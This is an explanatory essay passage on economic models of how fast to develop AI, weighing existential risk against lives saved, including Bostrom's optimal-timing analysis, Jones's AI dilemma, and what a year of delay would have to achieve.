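Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect a safer stage. As people get richer, another television adds less to their lives and survival matters more by comparison, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises with technology at first and then falls. This holds only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, safety spending can outpace new dangers, and governments choose safety policies sensibly.

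Faster technological progress can improve the odds of survival only slightly. In one worked example, civilisation has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival and currently faces a 0.1 per cent risk each year. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. An extra one-off risk of about 1.1 per cent would cancel that benefit, and many people who worry about rushing to superintelligence think the added risk is far higher.

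The result also holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. In one version, slow progress leaves a 13.5 per cent chance of survival, and faster progress leaves none. If AI development speeds up but legislation and alignment research do not, this example is more accurate than the main model.

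For transition risk, the answer depends on how the danger changes when experiments happen closer together. If the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development, going faster brings the same total risk sooner. If it rises more than proportionally, going faster increases the total risk. For example, if the yearly risk grows with speed to the power of 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total risk of developing a technology by about 41 per cent, while a power of 0.5 lowers it by about 29 per cent. There would be reason to expect a power above one if researchers had less time to study each AI system before building the next.

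In the newest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate may be finite, since faster growth can bring too much transition risk. Supporters of faster AI have taken up the argument, as in *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please! But Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their model does not support hostility to AI regulation, and they name Andreessen among those who hold that view. In their account, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

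It is doubtful that governments will regulate so sensibly. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a critic of an earlier version objected that rich countries may still build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh extended Bostrom's point about markets, saying he expected governments to spend too little on preventing extinction too. The critic's description fits a country racing China to build AI better than the model does.

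### If only people now alive count

The case for speed is much stronger if only people alive today matter. Bostrom recognised this in 2003 and worked it out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

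If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when x is below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

AI could also be launched after a limited delay, and waiting makes sense while it lowers the risk quickly enough. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before AI (0.025 in Bostrom's model), m₁ the rate afterwards (about 0.0007), and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). At that point, waiting slightly longer would save as many lives through added safety as it would lose through delay. The following results assume an initial risk of 50 per cent.

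| Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9.4 years | 19 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3.9 years | 3.4 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1.7 years | 1.0 per cent |

A long wait is worthwhile only if safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very slow research would achieve too little in that time and very fast research wouldn't need it. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest soon after a system is ready, when researchers can examine it directly. He therefore recommends developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a clumsy pause could backfire, for example by pushing the work into military programmes or by becoming permanent.

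Bostrom's simple model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years of life, but the actual rate is only about 0.75 per cent a year, or 170,000 deaths a day. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. The first years of delay would therefore see about a third as many deaths as the model implies, and later years would see more.

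The larger objection is moral, because counting expected years of life makes a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies no worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for centuries. Few people would accept the second, even though the expected years are the same. Bostrom adds versions of the analysis in which people care less about additional centuries, and these favour somewhat longer delays. He leaves out future generations entirely and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

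In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version predicted that people would quote it as vague support for acceleration and forget the qualifications. That seems likely, since the "97 per cent" figure is easier to remember than the advice to pause.

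### What extra wealth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for faster growth. In his model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone. When society should continue with AI and when it should stop depends, in the model, mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's living standards is worth 6 units, and AI makes everyone 55 times richer, roughly the result of 40 years of 10 per cent growth. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of well-being (log utility), the increase is worth ln 55, or about 4 units, which brings the total to 10. People should then accept a risk of up to 4/10, or 40 per cent. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, with the remaining gap proportional to 1/c, where c is consumption,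 further consumption adds little for people who already live comfortably. The whole increase is then worth less than 1 unit, and the limit falls to 14 per cent.

The contrast is sharper in Jones's full model. Jones (2025) reports in his slides that people with log utility would accept a 33 per cent risk of extinction, while people for whom extra consumption loses its value faster would accept 2 per cent or less. If AI also halves the death rate, even very cautious people would accept a risk of about 25 per cent. Cheaper goods are a weak reason to risk everyone's life, but curing cancer and heart disease is a much stronger one. Like Bostrom's result, Jones's treats a death from AI and a death from cancer as equally bad, and doesn't count the loss of the generations who would never be born.

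Houlden's "The AI Dilemma" (2024) extended the model to let people pause and make AI safer. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code and showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

Society can also spend more on safety without stopping AI development. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that if the risk is spread over twenty years, this could justify spending 5 per cent of national income each year, provided the money reduces the risk effectively. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile even when he places no value on future generations. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of national income during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality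 risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

### What a year of delay has to achieve

These models are closer to each other than their headline numbers make them appear. Suppose that AI will probably succeed, that success would end ageing, and that it would also remove other threats, which carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year. In a year of delay, about 0.75 per cent of people now alive would die ordinary deaths, and everyone would face the 0.1 per cent risk from other threats. For people now alive, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.85 percentage points. If AI would add only 20 years to each life, someone who dies just before it arrives loses about a third as much as the average person would lose in an extinction, and the threshold falls to about 0.35 points. For someone who cares mainly about a long future, it falls to about 0.1 points.

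The answer therefore depends on how much a year of delay would lower the risk from AI, how many lives AI would save and how much longer it would let people live. It also depends on how dangerous the world is without AI, how much weight future people deserve, and whether a delay would hold everywhere and end when it should. A pause that only careful developers observe may not lower the risk at all. Statisticians can count daily deaths, but nobody has measured how much a year of delay would reduce the risk.
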